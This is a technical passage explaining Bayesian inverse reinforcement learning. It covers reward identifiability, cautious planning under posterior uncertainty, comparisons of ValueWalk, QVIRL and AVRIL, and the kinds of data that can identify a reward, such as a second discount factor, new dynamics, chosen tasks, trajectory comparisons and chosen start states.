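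The MAP reward may not be unique in flat directions. In the two-action example with uniform priors on [−1, 1], every reward pair with the most likely difference has the same posterior density. The MAP estimate also doesn't show how wide the posterior is or account for the stakes. If one reward favors A by 10 and a more probable one favors B by 1, the MAP estimate is the one that favors B.

In the original environment, however, the choice between mean and MAP matters only through the identified part of the reward and its scale.

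### Unseen features and cautious planning

The posterior mean reward is least useful for unseen features. If the prior is centered on zero, a planner will avoid unseen lava, as the robot in Inverse Reward Design did, only if it is risk-averse and the posterior is still broad.

Suppose crossing one lava cell would save steps worth 0.1, and the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the mean. If lava's weight is 0 ± 0.125, the crossing scores 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the robot goes around. The unit-length constraint discussed earlier could shrink that standard deviation to 0.014 without any evidence about lava. The crossing would then score 0.1 − 0.028 ≈ 0.07, so the robot would drive through the lava.

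Bajgar and colleagues give a similar example in their QVIRL paper. A learner knows the rewards in a small grid except for one tile, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which does not show whether crossing the tile would have been better. From the corner below the tile, the path across it has a mean Q-value of 8.0 and the way around has 5.2, so the mean policy crosses. The cautious policy subtracts two standard deviations, which lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so it goes around. The standard deviation of the Q-value of crossing is therefore about 2.7. If an approximation had put it below about 1.4, the cautious policy would have crossed too.

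They also compared two policies for each method on the 100 random gridworlds described earlier. One maximizes the mean return under that method's posterior, and the other maximizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. The table gives each policy's return under the true reward, then its average and worst-case returns under ValueWalk's posterior, which serves as the reference. Scores are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100.

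| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The policy that is optimal under the true reward has a worst-case score of −4.1, far below the scores of the policies that QVIRL and ValueWalk produce. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, so many states still have a substantial probability of a negative reward. The optimal policy enters such states freely because they are good under the true reward. A low worst-case score can therefore mean that a policy is bad, or only that the demonstrations contain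 too little evidence that it is good.

The gains from caution are less clear. According to the paper, optimizing CVaR improves the worst case and lowers the mean return for all methods. For QVIRL, the worst-case score rises by 0.7, with standard errors of 2.8 and 3.9 on the two scores compared, while the posterior average falls by 17. For AVRIL, caution raises all three scores, contradicting the claim about the mean. ValueWalk's cautious policy gains 2.2 in the worst case and loses nothing under the true reward.

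In the same table, ValueWalk's mean policy scores 112 on average under the posterior but 75 under the true reward. The two averages would agree before normalization if the prior matched the process that created the gridworlds. Normalization may explain part of the gap, but a mismatched prior is another likely cause. The generator turned the best tenth of states into terminal states, while the prior gave every state the same N(−1, 3) distribution. The posterior therefore overrates unexplored ordinary states, where an agent could stay and collect a good reward forever.

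### Is caution only as good as the prior?

One objection to risk-averse planning is that the worst case for an unseen feature comes directly from the prior. If the analyst gives lava's weight a standard deviation of 0.01, the robot drives through it. If the reward of every unvisited state has a standard deviation of 10, the planner deducts 20 for entering one, so the robot avoids a shortcut through such a state even when it would save 15.

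Assumptions about how rewards depend on each other matter as much as the uncertainty in each reward. Suppose a robot scores a path by its mean reward minus two standard deviations. One path crosses nine unfamiliar cells, each with an N(0, 1) reward, and the detour has a reward of −10. If the nine rewards are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 3, so the path scores −6 and the robot takes it. If all nine cells are lava and share one weight, the standard deviation is 9, so the path scores −18 and the robot takes the detour. Each cell has the same prior in both cases, and the demonstrations can't show which assumption is right.

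The objection is correct, but it applies more strongly to planning with a single reward estimate, which usually gives lava a weight of zero.

The prior also doesn't have to be exact. In the example with the unknown tile, the cautious robot goes around the tile as long as the standard deviation of the Q-value is above about 1.4. An analyst can compute a similar threshold for any important choice, then check whether a reasonable prior could put the standard deviation on the other side. If doubling or halving the prior's width changes the decision, it may be best to take a safe action for now and collect data.

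### What would more data be worth?

In the earlier example, one reward favors A by 10 and the other favors B by 1. Without more data, the planner picks A and expects to gain 3.4 relative to B. It might instead first watch a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 choose once between A and B. If the demonstrator picks B, the reward that favors A becomes practically impossible, and the planner switches to B. Observing the choice before deciding raises the expected gain to 3.84. Knowing the true reward would raise it to 4.0, so one observed choice provides almost three quarters of the possible improvement.

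The same calculation gives exactly zero for demonstrations that leave the relevant direction flat. An analyst should therefore ask which kind of data could inform that direction before asking how much to collect:

| Data | What they can inform | Main conditions | What stays unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second discount factor | Shaping | Soft-optimal demonstrators, known α; actions lead to sufficiently different states | A constant |
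| Different dynamics | Shaping, and features absent from the first environment | Soft-optimal demonstrators, known α; no shaping is common to both environments, apart from a constant | A constant |
| Chosen tasks with known task rewards | The reward of every state, including its scale | A perfectly optimal demonstrator; bounded rewards that depend only on the state | A constant |
| Comparisons of trajectories | Shaping, most reliably if the trajectories start in different states | A correct model of how people compare | A constant if lengths are equal; scale if reliability is unknown |
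| Chosen starting states | Weakly informed directions, and states that were out of reach | A correct demonstrator model | Shaping |

### A second environment

To see how observing a second agent with discount factor γ' can identify the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues proved, split the shaping term from the first environment into two parts:

γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = (γ'E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + (γ − γ')E[Φ(s')].

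The part in parentheses is ordinary shaping for the second agent and has no effect on its choices. The rest can change those choices because it acts as a bonus of (γ − γ')Φ(s') for arriving in s'. If γ = 0.9 and γ' = 0.5, two states whose potentials differ by 10 have bonuses that differ by 4. If γ' = 0.89, the bonuses differ by only 0.1, and measuring the potential equally well takes on the order of a thousand times as many demonstrations. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, since errors in the estimated policies carry over to the reward.

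Choices can reveal an arrival bonus only if the available actions lead to different states. This is why *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds the same condition for learning the reward from a second discount factor as for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. The stay-or-switch environment meets this condition, but the earlier example of alternating days and evenings does not, so even adding a less patient demonstrator would not reveal whether the person values the days or the evenings more.

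New dynamics help in a similar way. If actions lead to a different distribution of next states, the old shaping leaves a bonus equal to γ times the change in expected potential. In the closed café example with β = 1, a person who knows the café is closed goes out 88% of the time if w = 2 and 0.1% of the time if w = −7. Observing a few such mornings would resolve the uncertainty in the earlier prediction.

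Adamczyk and colleagues give the general condition under which demonstrations in two environments cannot detect a change in the reward: the change must be shaping by some potential Φ in the first environment and by some potential Ψ in the second. When the tasks never end, adding a constant to every reward always meets this condition. If no other change meets it, the demonstrations identify the reward up to an additive constant.

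*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for this condition. For each action, the test places the matrix I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In a gridworld with 100 states, changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2, or changing only the discount factor, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

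These results assume α is known. Otherwise, the reward's scale is also unidentified. It may be hard to find two people with the same reward and different discount factors, but one person whose surroundings change can serve as both agents if their reward stays the same.

### When partial identification is enough

An analyst who only wants good behavior in one new environment may not need to identify the whole reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. So if the remaining uncertainty could cause mistakes in that environment, demonstrations there would reduce it.

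The paper tests this on a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. Because the firm cannot influence its productivity, no number of experts can identify an arbitrary reward. With two experts who face different productivity risks, the combined table has rank 552, which leaves 248 flat directions, including the constant. A rank of 799 would be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The two experts' behavior was still enough to predict behavior under a third level of risk. If the analyst also knows that the reward is a weighted sum of three particular features, the two experts identify it exactly.

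### Choosing the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner designs the tasks. The person has a fixed, unknown reward for each state, and each task adds a known reward to it. The person can remain in a state or move to a reference state with a total reward of zero. If the person remains, the state's unknown reward plus the task reward is at least zero. The learner then changes the task reward and repeats the test, each time halving the range of possible values for the unknown reward.

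One demonstration tests every state at once, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.01, relative to the reference state. The known task rewards also set the scale. The only remaining uncertainty is a constant added to every state's reward, and Amin and colleagues prove that it never affects which policy is optimal in the tasks they consider.

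The method assumes that the person always chooses optimally and counts the task reward at face value. A single mistake makes the search discard the half of the range that contains the true value, and a Boltzmann demonstrator makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, where the search places its tests. A Bayesian version would have to repeat the tests near the threshold.

When the learner cannot choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues limit how many mistakes it can make, but they give no general guarantee that it will identify the reward. With d unknown parameters, their algorithm falls short of the person's reward by more than ε at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) times, as long as the person demonstrates the right behavior after each such mistake. For example, a learner that always faces the same task may learn almost nothing about the reward, but it can still do the task as well as the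 person by copying one demonstration.

### Comparisons of trajectories

People can also compare two trajectories instead of demonstrating one. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues that uses such comparisons, and notes that each comparison generally carries less information than a demonstration but is useful when good demonstrations are hard to provide.

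Comparisons can provide information about shaping directions that demonstrations do not identify. Suppose a person compares switching in state 1 with switching in state 2, and judges only the immediate rewards. With γ = 0.9, raising the potential of state 1 by 10 changes the difference between these rewards by 19, so the person's answers carry information about the potential. If the person also considers what follows each action, the difference changes by 10, and the answers are still informative.

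The information in comparisons from the same starting state depends more on whether people consider future rewards. The same potential changes the difference between staying and switching in state 1 by 9 if the person judges only immediate rewards, but by zero if the person also considers future rewards, because the person is then comparing Q-values, as a demonstrator does. An analyst who wrongly assumes that people judge only immediate rewards would report a narrow posterior in a direction about which the answers gave no information.

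Comparisons of equally long trajectories don't identify a constant added to the reward, and the scale of the inferred reward depends on how reliably we assume people pick the better trajectory. The same is true of the rankings in Bayesian REX.

### Choosing where the demonstrator starts

Active learning methods usually keep the environment fixed and choose only the state where the next demonstration starts. A new start state can quickly reduce uncertainty in directions about which earlier demonstrations gave little information, or place the demonstrator beside lava that it couldn't reach from an earlier start, but it can't reduce uncertainty along a shaping direction.

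*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes learning the reward itself, which a researcher studying the motives of mice would want, from learning a good policy, which an engineer might want. The engineer needs no more data to compare two actions once it is clear which one is better, even if the size of the difference remains uncertain. To learn a good policy, the paper's method chooses starting states for new demonstrations by how much they are likely to reveal about the current policy's mistakes. If the policy loses less than ε(1 − γ) at each state, its total loss stays below ε.

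Choosing queries by the wrong kind of uncertainty can stop learning altogether. A method that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023 requests demonstrations from states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. One test environment contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks among them at random, and its choices stay unpredictable however many the learner has seen. The method can therefore keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

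The quality of the posterior also affects how well a method can select new demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues used three methods to choose up to 30 short demonstrations in random gridworlds. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. They suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates changed too little after new demonstrations to guide the choice of the next one.
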